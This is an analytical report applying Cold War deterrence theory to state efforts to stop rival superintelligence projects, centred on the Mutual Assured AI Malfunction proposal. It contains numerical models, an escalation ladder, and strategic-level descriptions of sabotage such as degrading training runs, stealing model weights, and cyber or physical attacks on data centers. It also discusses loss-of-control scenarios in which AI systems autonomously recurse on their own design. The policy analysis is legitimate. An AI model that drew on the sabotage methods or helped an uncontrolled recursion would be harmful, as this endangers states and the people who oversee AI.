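# Deterrence by denial and by punishment against AI development programs

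## What the two threats are and what they would be aimed at

Deterrence means keeping another party from doing something by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Deterrence by denial makes a state expect that the act will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the state even if the act succeeds. Strategists developed both ideas during the Cold War, mostly while thinking about how to keep Soviet armies out of Western Europe, and in the past few years some have applied them to artificial intelligence. A government that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to disable the project (denial) or to harm the rival elsewhere, for instance by cutting off trade (punishment). In this report, the deterring state is the government that makes the threat, and the racing state is the government whose project is the target. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China,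 and either could be in either position.

### Denial and punishment in Cold War theory

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in a Princeton research monograph of January 1959, and built on the distinction in a 1961 book, *Deterrence and Defense*. For Snyder, armies provided denial and the strategic nuclear arsenal provided punishment. In a 1960 article, which Rushby (2025) quotes in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, he described denial as having forces that "can block the enemy's military forces from making territorial gains". Punishment meant that if Soviet troops crossed into West Germany, American bombers and missiles would devastate the Soviet Union, wherever the front line was by then.

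The distinction mattered because a weapon can deter without being any use for defense. Snyder wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defense reduces the enemy's capability to do harm (quoted in Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). A tank division on the border served both purposes. A nuclear missile across the Atlantic might frighten Moscow but could not hold ground. Torsvoll (2017), in a review of *Deterrence and Defense*, notes that as a result a country may be able to repel an invasion without being able to hurt the invader's homeland, or the other way round.

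An attacker had good reason to believe that troops would defend their ground, and could count them beforehand, but the losses they could inflict were bearable. Nuclear retaliation would be far worse, but its damage was much harder to estimate, and the threat was harder to believe because carrying it out would invite the same in return. Snyder saw the two threats as linked. Enough ground troops to prevent a quick seizure of territory made the nuclear threat more believable, because no one expects an occupier to give back land it has taken. Too many troops suggested that NATO hoped to avoid using nuclear weapons at all. Yamashita, following Snyder, puts the turning point at about 40 divisions. Snyder also warned in 1959 against looking for an "absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment. An army that blocks an invasion also punishes the attacker by killing some of its soldiers.

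### Force, coercion and compellence

The economist Thomas Schelling drew a different distinction, between brute force and coercion, in "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or blocks something directly, and its success depends only on whether the other side is strong enough to resist. Coercion threatens the other side with pain it wants to avoid, in order to change its decision. Schelling's example is jail. A government measures success by how many criminals it has locked up if the aim is to confine them, but by how few it has to lock up if the aim is to frighten people out of crime.

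Unlike brute force, coercion requires the target to know what conduct will lead to the threatened harm and to believe that it can avoid that harm by complying. This belief is called assurance. A state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to comply.

Deterrence by denial does not fit neatly into this scheme, because the act it threatens is brute force but the threat itself is coercive. A state that bombs a rival's data center because it has given up on changing the rival's mind is using only brute force. But if the state makes known that it will bomb the data center should the rival begin a particular kind of research, and the rival holds off, the threat has coerced the rival without an attack.

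A later chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, separates deterring an act from what Schelling called compellence, the use of threats to make an adversary do something. They differ in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road can wait and leave the oncoming driver to decide whether to collide. Making a parked driver clear the road is harder, because the oncoming driver has to be going too fast to stop while the parked driver still has time to see this and move. A compellent threat usually requires the threatener to start inflicting harm and continue until the target acts, so the threatener must be able to bear doing so for that long. The threat also needs a deadline. Anne-Marie Slaughter, in an introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, counts any attempt to make a state stop something already under way as compellence, because by then deterrence has failed.

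The distinction matters for AI because companies are already working toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Demanding that they stop is compellence, while demanding that they never take some further step is deterrence, provided the step still lies ahead and both sides would recognize it. Schelling also warned about gradual steps, using the example of a child told not to go in the water, who dangles a foot, then stands, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight. If AI research is automated gradually, a deterring state's task could become compellence without the line being plainly crossed on any single day.

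### What there is to attack

A frontier AI project tries to build systems more capable than any that exist. Its most visible part is compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI. The project houses very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. In a training run, the chips process vast amounts of data over weeks or months and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, so that they don't have to start over after a fault. After the main run, they often improve the model considerably with further training and with software that lets it act as an agent. The project also includes the algorithms, meaning the methods and code used in this work, and the staff who understand them.

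These parts differ in how hard they are to destroy. Chips and buildings are physical, expensive and slow to replace. Weights and algorithms are information, so a missile that destroys a data center does not affect a checkpoint stored in another city. Staff carry much of what they know in their heads. An attack on the computing hardware removes what the developer needs to continue, while an attack on a training run may erase only the work done since the last uncorrupted checkpoint.

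The hardware also comes from few sources, and Taiwan is central to the supply chain. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, as an input that every serious project needs and that governments can try to control.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two main reasons a state might go to such lengths against a rival's computers. The first is military dominance. AI might speed up weapons research so much that its owner could subdue other countries while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. The owner might even be able to neutralize those deterrents, for example by revealing where missile submarines are hiding, an outcome they call a strategic monopoly. No one has built such weapons and the forecast may be wrong, but a government acts on what it believes about its rival's prospects.

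The other reason is fear of losing control through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, they point out, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think that people who ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. The resulting disaster would harm other states as well as the one racing. Winning the race would satisfy a government that feared only being dominated, but a government that fears loss of control has reason to worry even about an ally's project or its own.

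In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that countries which had agreed to halt frontier AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data center from the air. The present debate, though, began in 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They argue that the great powers are already in this position. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other, but it is a little misleading because mutual assured destruction rests almost purely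 on punishment, while the core threat in MAIM is denial.

### Sorting the options by where the cost falls

Denial and punishment are easy to confuse when the target is a data center rather than an advancing army. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI, defines denial as making a state expect its act to be more likely to fail, and punishment as threatening harm beyond the act itself that would leave the state worse off even if the act succeeded. An option can therefore be classified by whether it harms the project or something the racing state would have kept had the project succeeded. One way to apply this test is to imagine that the deterring state carries out its threat and the project succeeds anyway. Any loss the racing state still bears, apart from the lost time, is punishment.

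| Option | Cost to the project | Cost outside the project | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a training run | Work since the last sound checkpoint | Almost none | Denial |
| Strike on a data center | Compute, perhaps a run in progress | Valuable property, ordinary computing services, possibly lives | Mixed, mainly denial |
| Export controls on chips | Future compute | Slower growth in other industries that use the chips | Mixed, mainly denial |
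| Blockade of chip supply | Future compute | Electronics and other trade | Mixed |
| Trade sanctions | Little, unless they drain its budget | Lost trade and income | Punishment |
| Attack on a power grid | Electricity for data centers | Electricity for homes, hospitals and factories | Mixed, mainly punishment |

Corrupting a training run comes closest to pure denial, and it shows the drawback of pure denial. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, as MIRI notes, so they have a fair chance of noticing the interference and can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Because the sabotage damages nothing else of theirs, it does little harm to anyone if it fails to stop the project.

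Destroying a data center, by contrast, removes compute that the project needs and also destroys property that the racing state would have used for years. Many data centers serve ordinary customers too. How much of the effect counts as punishment depends partly on where the data center is. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to place AI infrastructure far from population centers, which would spare lives and so bring a strike closer to pure denial, though the state would still lose the money spent on buildings and chips. MIRI observes that a cautious leadership might hold back for fear of losing a massive investment. The threat would then work partly as punishment, even though those who made it meant it as denial.

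Export controls deny a project its inputs. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and MIRI identifies export controls as the one measure of this kind already in use against AI progress. Their harm extends beyond the project, because the same chips run commercial AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic power to depend increasingly on how many chips a country has. Export controls may not be deterrence at all. A state that already withholds chips, and will continue to do so whatever its rival does, makes no threat and offers no assurance. In Schelling's terms, it is denying access by force of position. The controls would become coercive if the state offered to relax them in exchange for restraint.

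A blockade of chip supply reaches further, since it stops shipments from third countries as well as the blockader's own. It doesn't affect chips already installed, and it takes time to do harm. Schelling thought this slowness was an advantage. Cutting off supplies "does little the first day and not much more the second", so there is no sudden blow that demands a response, and the other side has to decide how long to hold out. That makes a blockade a typical tool of compellence. But a blockade around Taiwan would also cut off chips to much of the world's electronics industry, including the blockader's, so it would be hard to meet Schelling's condition that the pressure must be tolerable to whoever applies it.

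Trade sanctions are the opposite of corrupted training because they leave the project alone and take away income unrelated to it. The usual definition of punishment assumes that the deterring state can still impose the penalty after the act has succeeded. This assumption is a problem with AI because, if success brought a strategic monopoly, the racing state might be able to break the sanctions or dictate their removal. Sanctions against a superintelligence project would therefore have to take effect before the project finished, or at least look certain to outlast it.

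An attack on a power grid is harder to classify, because the answer depends largely on how wide an area loses power. Cutting the supply to one data center is denial, but blacking out a whole region to reach it is mostly punishment, whatever the planners intended. Schelling saw a similar dual effect in the bombing of London in 1940, which was pure violence to the people under the bombs but a drain on efficiency for Churchill's government to manage. A blackout would likewise be a loss of power to the project's managers and a direct injury to everyone else. The racing state's leaders would have to guess whether their rival had intended denial or punishment.

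### Denial on someone else's territory

In Snyder's examples, denial always takes place on the territory of the defender or an ally. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) describes the aggressor's losses under classic denial as coming from the act of aggression itself, in the place where it happens, and contrasts this with counter-attack. The political scientist Michael Mazarr, whom Rushby cites, says more bluntly that a capability to deny amounts to a capability to defend. An AI project, however, crosses no border. It sits inside the racing state, so the deterring state can make it fail only by withholding its own exports or by interfering inside that state.

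This changes who has to act first. In Snyder's case, the invader starts the fighting by advancing into the defending army. In the AI case, the deterring state has to find out what its rival is doing, judge that it has gone too far, and then attack first. The public would see a country attacked on its own soil when, as far as they knew, it was training software.

It also changes which capabilities the deterring state can demonstrate. Samuel Zilincik and Tim Sweijs argue, in Rushby's summary, that denial is easier to signal than a willingness to punish because a state can demonstrate its capabilities in exercises. But a secret way into a rival's computer network loses its value once the rival learns of it, so a state that relies on covert sabotage has to make its threat without proving that it can carry it out. Missiles and aircraft avoid this problem, but any attack with them would be overt.

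Both differences bear on whether the literature's common preference for denial over punishment applies to AI programs. Mazarr regards denial as inherently more reliable, and the historian Lawrence Freedman agrees, because denial gives the defender control of the situation if the threat has to be carried out. MIRI, drawing on Mazarr, adds that strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less escalatory. These judgments are about armies defending a frontier. They may also hold for sabotage in another country, but someone would have to show that separately.

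Such sabotage can properly be called denial. Zilincik and Sweijs, in *Beyond deterrence*, distinguish four ways of frustrating an adversary's military power, including eliminating the capability outright. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces part of the confusion over the term to its use in two traditions, one concerned with coercion and the other with control. Threatening a strike to disable a rival's data centers is coercion, but carrying it out is control. Such a strike most resembles a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

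## When each threat deters: a simple model with numbers

Whether either threat would stop a racing state depends on how its leaders weigh the benefits of winning against the risks. A simple model helps show which quantities matter and how large they must be for deterrence to work. The numbers are made up for illustration, and the model assumes that leaders choose the option with the best expected outcome.

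### The racing state's choice

A state that holds back gets 0. A state that races pays a cost c and gains V if its project succeeds. The deterring state carries out sabotage with probability r, and the sabotage then defeats the project with probability d, so the project fails with probability rd and succeeds with probability 1 − rd. The deterring state also imposes a punishment costing P with probability q, whether or not the project succeeds. On average, racing pays (1 − rd)V − c − qP. The threats deter it when that is less than zero, or in other words when

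(1 − rd)V < c + qP

Denial lowers the left-hand side by making success less likely, and punishment raises the right-hand side by increasing the harm the racing government would suffer for trying. All of these quantities are that government's own estimates. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than the technology's actual pace.

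Suppose the prize is worth 100 and racing costs 5. Without any punishment, rd has to exceed 0.95 to deter racing. This is demanding because r and d must then each exceed 0.95. If the racing state sees a one-in-ten chance that its rival will back down, r is 0.9 and even perfect sabotage would not deter it. Now suppose rd is 0.6. Racing is then worth 40 − 5 = 35 on average, so the expected punishment, qP, has to exceed 35. If the leaders put the chance of punishment, q, at one half, the harm to them, P, must exceed 70.

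With a prize of 1,000 and the same cost of racing, denial alone deters only if rd is above 0.995. If rd is 0.6, the expected punishment must exceed 395 to deter.

| Chance that sabotage defeats the project (rd) | Expected punishment must exceed, if V = 100 | Expected punishment must exceed, if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 995 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 395 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 45 |
| 0.99 | No punishment needed | 5 |

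A very large prize makes denial harder because even a small chance of winning can be worth the cost of racing. Denial deters only if rd exceeds 1 − c/V, which approaches 1 as V grows. When the prize is 1,000, a 1% chance of winning it is worth 10, twice the cost of racing. Punishment has to grow roughly in proportion to the prize, but there is a limit to how much one state can hurt another short of war. For example, once a country has lost all its foreign trade, more trade sanctions can't hurt it further. Heavier punishments also tend to hurt the punisher more, which makes the threat less credible and so lowers q.

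The two threats can make up for each other's shortfalls. At a prize of 1,000, raising rd from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the required punishment from 395 to 95. A state that can't deter with either threat alone might still succeed with both.

If the cost of racing, c, were close to zero, only certain failure would deter it. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, makes this point about the reverse problem, deterring attacks on AI projects. If an attack costs almost nothing, an attacker has little reason not to try it, however poor its chances.

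### How large the prize is

Much therefore depends on whether superintelligence would bring the larger prize. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state could escape a nuclear-armed rival's retaliation only by destroying nearly all of the rival's weapons in a first strike or by building a near-perfect defense. A first strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together, and the rival could add decoys and hide weapons. A perfect missile shield would push the rival toward other means of delivery, such as smuggling. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

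If Fearon is right, V is smaller and both threats work better. But the harm to the deterring state is also smaller, so it has less reason to threaten anything. Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

The risk of losing control of the system also reduces the expected value of the prize. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that people who want to race assume superintelligence could overpower a superpower's armed forces. If the state that built such a system lost control of it, the system would also threaten that state's survival. Suppose success brings a 70% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 30% chance of losing 1,000. The prize is then worth 400 on average, and at an rd of 0.6 the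 expected punishment has to exceed 155 to deter, instead of 395.

Fear of the rival makes a state harder to deter. If the rival will win whenever the racing state doesn't, and defeat would mean a loss of 100, then a successful project both gains 100 and avoids losing 100, so the effective prize is 200. Denial alone then deters only if rd exceeds 0.975, and at an rd of 0.6 the expected punishment must exceed 75.

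Real leaders don't decide by averages alone. A chance of failure too low to deter a leader who does might still deter a cautious one, but MIRI notes that fear or ambition could lead governments to accept gambles they would normally refuse.

### The deterring state's choice

The value of r depends on whether sabotage would be worthwhile for the deterring state. Let H be the harm that this state avoids if the project fails, and let E be the expected harm to it from any escalation by the racing state in response. Sabotage is worthwhile only if dH is greater than E.

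If H is 200, E is 100 and sabotage has an 80% chance of working, sabotage is worth 160. That is more than E, so the deterring state goes ahead. If the racing state hardens its project until the chance is only 40%, sabotage is worth 80, which is less than E, and the deterring state holds off. The racing state then no longer has to fear an attack, even though one might still have worked. Hardening therefore weakens denial in two ways, by making sabotage less effective and by making the threat of it less credible.

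In practice, the racing state would have to guess at its rival's fear of escalation. If it thinks E is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, then r equals d, and rd is d squared. Sabotage with a 90% chance of working gives an rd of 0.81. Hardening that cuts the chance to 45% lowers rd to about 0.2, so halving the chance that sabotage works cuts its deterrent value to a quarter.

There are reasons to think E would be high. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A deterring state would then have to accept an enormous risk to be confident of stopping a project. Delaney also expects fear of escalation to hold China back, especially if the United States had publicly committed itself to retaliate. But he gives a 60%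 chance that China, if it expected disempowerment, would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. He puts the chance that China would expect disempowerment at 70%, so the overall chance of such attacks is about 0.42. If six months were enough to defeat the project, rd would be 0.42, and with a prize of 100 the expected punishment would have to exceed 53.

The racing state may find it hard to raise E by threatening to sabotage its rival's AI in return. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state losing the race might welcome that exchange, like a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. The racing state would have to threaten something its rival values more, which brings both closer to war. Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the deterring state's sabotage threat then relies on two preferences. China, as the deterring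 state, must prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States must prefer conceding some AI development to war with China.

Punishment has a different weakness. Punishing the racing state after its project has succeeded prevents nothing and usually harms the punisher too. Some punishments are in the punisher's interest anyway, such as refusing to sell military technology to a state that has just become more dangerous. For the rest, a government's most obvious reason to punish is to keep its reputation for carrying out threats. But that reputation is valuable only if it will matter in later disputes, and a state facing a rival's strategic monopoly may not expect many. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see a similar difficulty in holding a dominant state to its promises, because states normally enforce promises through repeated dealings.

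A punishment that follows only if the project succeeds must also be larger. With an rd of 0.6 and a prize of 100, the racing state has a 40% chance of winning the prize and then facing the penalty. The cost of racing is 5, which is 40% of 12.5, so the threat deters only if the prize minus the expected penalty is less than 12.5. The expected penalty after success therefore has to exceed 87.5. With a prize of 1,000 it has to exceed 987.5, almost the whole prize, and by then the racing state may be strong enough to prevent the punishment. Earlier sanctions might still change the outcome, but they work as compellence, with the difficulties Schelling described.

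### When a delay amounts to denial

In the model, sabotage either defeats the project or fails. Real sabotage would often cause a delay, which defeats the project if it lasts longer than the racing state's lead. If a state is six months ahead, a nine-month delay puts it three months behind its rival, without the monopoly it was racing for, while a three-month delay only halves its lead. The shorter delay may still have some value, since Delaney argues that supremacy depends on the size of the capability gap rather than on who crosses a threshold first.

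One can therefore treat d as the chance that the delay exceeds the lead. If an attack could delay the project by 0 to 12 months, with every length equally likely, d is 0.75 against a three-month lead and 0.25 against a nine-month lead. If the prize is worth 100 and sabotage is certain, the expected punishment must exceed 20 to deter the project with the three-month lead and 70 to deter the one with the nine-month lead. Katzke and Futerman reason similarly when they suggest that an adversary might accept the risk of escalation if a limited attack could remove the American lead.

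A close race makes sabotage more effective, but also less tempting, because a state just behind the leader has less to fear. In a related argument against MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an intelligence recursion could turn such a lead into an insurmountable one. If so, the deterring state has to delay its rival before the recursion widens the gap.

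The deterring state must also keep developing AI while its rival is delayed. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. If each side loses six months, the lead stays the same. MIRI acknowledges that these exercises are a limited sample.

Some states would not benefit from a delay just because it outlasts their rival's lead. Russia's AI industry is weak, so a few months' delay would not let it catch up with the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Catching up would not make a state that fears loss of control any safer. Such a state benefits from a delay only if someone uses the time to make the technology safer or to agree on limits.

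### Why the two sides might fail to strike a bargain

Sabotage could lead to a war that hurts both sides, so both seem to have good reason to make a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states ever fight when a bargain could spare them the harm. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both states may prefer some bargain to war, but one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. In Fearon's account, this inability causes preventive war between rational states, and the growth of a rival's power is not enough on its own.

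Suppose that two states divide 100 a year for ten years. A war costs each of them 10 and gives the winner everything from then on. Today each would win half the time, but after the first year a new technology will reduce one state's chance to 10%. For this declining state, a war now is worth half of 1,000, minus 10, or 490. If it waits, it can get at most the full 100 in the first year. After that, the rising state needs to offer only what the declining state could expect from fighting, which is 10% of 900, minus 10, or 80. Waiting is therefore worth at most 180, so the declining state does better to attack. An even split for all ten years would give each side 500 and avoid the war, but the rising state would gain by breaking the agreement after the first year.

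Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive war and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis. A superintelligence project fits both descriptions, because the disputed project would itself shift the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, also treats commitment problems as the more important of two causes of war. The other cause is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it.

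Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise its rivals not to use superior AI to threaten their survival. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh whatever even an aggressive American government could gain by breaking it. Penalties that look severe today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Even if a rival trusted the present leaders, it might not trust their successors, or might expect those leaders to change once they had overwhelming power.

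Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. Suppose it gives even odds to each of three things: that such domination is possible, that the United States will achieve it, and that the United States would then use it. If these chances are independent, the expected harm is an eighth of the full amount, so an H of 200 falls to 25. Sabotage would then no longer be worth an escalation cost of 100. Some reassurance might therefore prevent an attack even if the rival never fully trusted the promise.

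### Assurance and what the deterring state has to know

The racing state needs assurance as well, which the basic model takes for granted by giving a state that holds back a payoff of 0. Suppose instead that a state which holds back still faces punishment with probability s. Only the difference between q and s then deters it, and the condition becomes

(1 − rd)V < c + (q − s)P

Suppose the prize is 100, rd is 0.6 and the punishment is a loss of 100. If racing brings a 50% chance of punishment and holding back brings none, racing adds 50 to the state's expected punishment, which is more than the 35 required to deter it. If holding back still carries a 20% chance, racing adds only 30, and the state does better by racing. If the chance is the same either way, the state gains nothing by holding back, however severe the punishment.

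The same applies to sabotage. A state has less to lose by racing if it expects its rival to sabotage its ordinary AI industry whether or not it races. It will especially doubt the rival's promises if the rival is racing too. Delaney expects that China would provoke escalation if it sabotaged American projects while pushing ahead with its own. But he thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own work if the United States slowed down. Such a deal would also reduce the fear of losing to the rival, which doubled the effective prize in the earlier example. Mazarr proposes that both countries formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, but concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

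How far assurance can go depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore commit sabotage, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Reliable verification could solve a trust dilemma, but in a one-round prisoner's dilemma a state would cheat even on a rival it trusted completely, so something else has to restrain it. The two models differ in how each side values winning. Katzke and Futerman weigh the risks of war and loss of control against the benefits of winning, and Root also finds that risks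 such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

Assurance also requires good intelligence, because a deterring state that mistakes ordinary work for a forbidden project will attack a state that has complied. To use sabotage well, the deterring state has to know where the project is, how far along it is and how long an attack would delay it. To punish, it doesn't need to know where any data center is, but it still has to know that its rival has crossed the line and what the rival's leaders would hate to lose. The rival also has to understand what the punishment is for. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who did it, since the racing state still risks losing its project.

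AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because without inspections the deterring state can't tell when to carry out the threat. It suggests that a state might have to threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI to get inspections. That would mean relying on punishment to make denial workable.

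### The objection that sabotage is no worse than complying

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a more basic objection to denial in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting AI development would have essentially the same result for a state as a successful attack, "loss of the program". The state might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

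The model supports them. A state that holds back gets 0, and one that races and is successfully sabotaged gets −5. By racing, the state risks only 5 for a chance at 100, so rd has to be very high before denial alone deters it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to race. The deterring state could reserve its most severe threats for especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so push its rival toward safer ones. The rival would have to spend money on hardening its project that could have gone to research. If it hardened the project and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions.

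Threatening only the most dangerous methods is the strongest part of this reply, because a state that complies can then keep a valuable AI program. Suppose that the permitted program is worth 30 and that sabotage of a forbidden one would destroy it too, perhaps because both use the same data centers. With a prize of 100, denial alone now requires an rd above 0.65 instead of 0.95. If sabotage could stop the recursion while leaving the permitted program intact, the requirement would be about 0.93, because a state caught racing would still keep that program. The threat deters better when the damage spreads beyond the forbidden work, which also makes it more like punishment. The effect is weaker when the prize is very large. For example, if V is 1,000 and the permitted program is still worth 30, rd has to exceed 0.965.

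The argument about hardening costs is weaker. If spending 20 on hardening reduces a state's rd from 0.9 to 0.5, its average gain from racing for a prize of 100 rises from 5 to 25. Spending on protection slows a project only if the money would have helped the project more elsewhere.

Slowing a determined racer may be worth doing, but it is different from persuading a state not to race. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to work in practice because they doubt that a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it anticipated a robust response. Against a rival that kept hardening its project, that response would include what they call "sober next steps". They don't specify these, but if sabotage had already failed to stop the project, the remaining options would be heavier attacks on it or penalties imposed elsewhere.

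## The case for threatening the project itself

In the model, denial deters a racing state only if its leaders think the project will almost certainly fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe leaders should expect failure. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, and that the projects able to produce one are large, visible and fragile. They conclude that rivals will disable these projects, and that a state that expects this will hold back.

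### From fear to restraint

A superintelligence could endanger other states whether or not its owner kept control of it, so a well-run project does not reassure a rival government. Promises wouldn't help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They expect governments to notice the danger in time, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when much less is at stake.

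Wildeford and Delaney question whether the danger is that great. AI may advance without any sudden jump, China could keep up by stealing American model weights, and nuclear powers might protect their arsenals well enough to still be able to retaliate. A government would also have to be very sure of the danger before risking war. In a comment under their article, one defender of MAIM agreed that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident the gap between them would stay small. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a small lead could suddenly become a large one.

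The argument that frontier AI projects are fragile rests on their size. Hendrycks and Khoja describe billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. They call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Even a government project would be hard to keep secret. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, suggested a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would easily spot the facility for such a project, and that China would not wait quietly for it to succeed.

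This requires no treaty, and a single alarmed rival is enough to stop a project. Suppose three states could each sabotage it, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 87.5%. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because each state would prefer that another took the risk of provoking the racing state. Few states could seriously damage an American or Chinese project anyway.

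Wildeford and Delaney also point out that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They consider sabotage to be self-defense against a bid for total dominance, which they see as the aggressive act. But a norm that changes only after governments recognize the danger can't make the threat credible before then.

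Even if rivals would certainly attack, the racing state might still go ahead, since a failed project may leave it little worse off than complying. The inference that states will hold back because rivals will attack is therefore the weakest step in the argument. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs what states will do with what they should do. The defender who commented on their article admitted that the paper could have been clearer. On that reading, the paper describes AI projects as vulnerable today and rivals as having reasons to exploit this, and it recommends that states keep their projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

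Hendrycks and colleagues also argue for deterrence by rejecting three alternatives. They think leaving AI unrestricted would give terrorists dangerous capabilities. A voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. An attempt at monopoly would provoke the attacks already described. These objections do not rule out an agreed halt that states enforce by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this position when they describe deterrence as a path toward enforceable agreements.

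### The ladder from espionage to broader hostilities

Hendrycks and colleagues set out an escalation ladder for MAIM, in which a deterring state starts with quiet interference and resorts to more severe measures if that fails.

| Rung | Examples | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Monitoring developers' communications, devices and buildings | Neither, but it makes later denial possible |
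| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Denial |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupting data centers or the power plants that supply them, deleting code | Mainly denial |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or their power plants | Mainly denial |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers at once, threatening assets unrelated to AI | Denial and, for the unrelated assets, clearly punishment |

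Most of these actions harm the project, and any other damage is a side effect. Only the top rung includes harm that does nothing to stop the project and would remain a loss even if the project succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve that rung for dire circumstances, but they also suggest that a state could threaten non-AI assets to stop a rival from completing an underground data center. They turn to punishment in the case where denial looks least likely to work.

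Stealing model weights is an unusual form of sabotage because the victim still has its model. In the comment defending MAIM, theft counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. It denies the racing state its monopoly without stopping its work. That might satisfy a government that fears domination, but a government that fears loss of control would be worse off, since two states would then have the dangerous system.

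Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the lower rungs of the escalation ladder will be enough and think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want states to expand their ability to disrupt AI projects with cyberattacks. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a disappointing model might not look like the result of sabotage. The attacker could then do serious damage with little diplomatic fallout. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program.

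### Measures to keep the standoff stable

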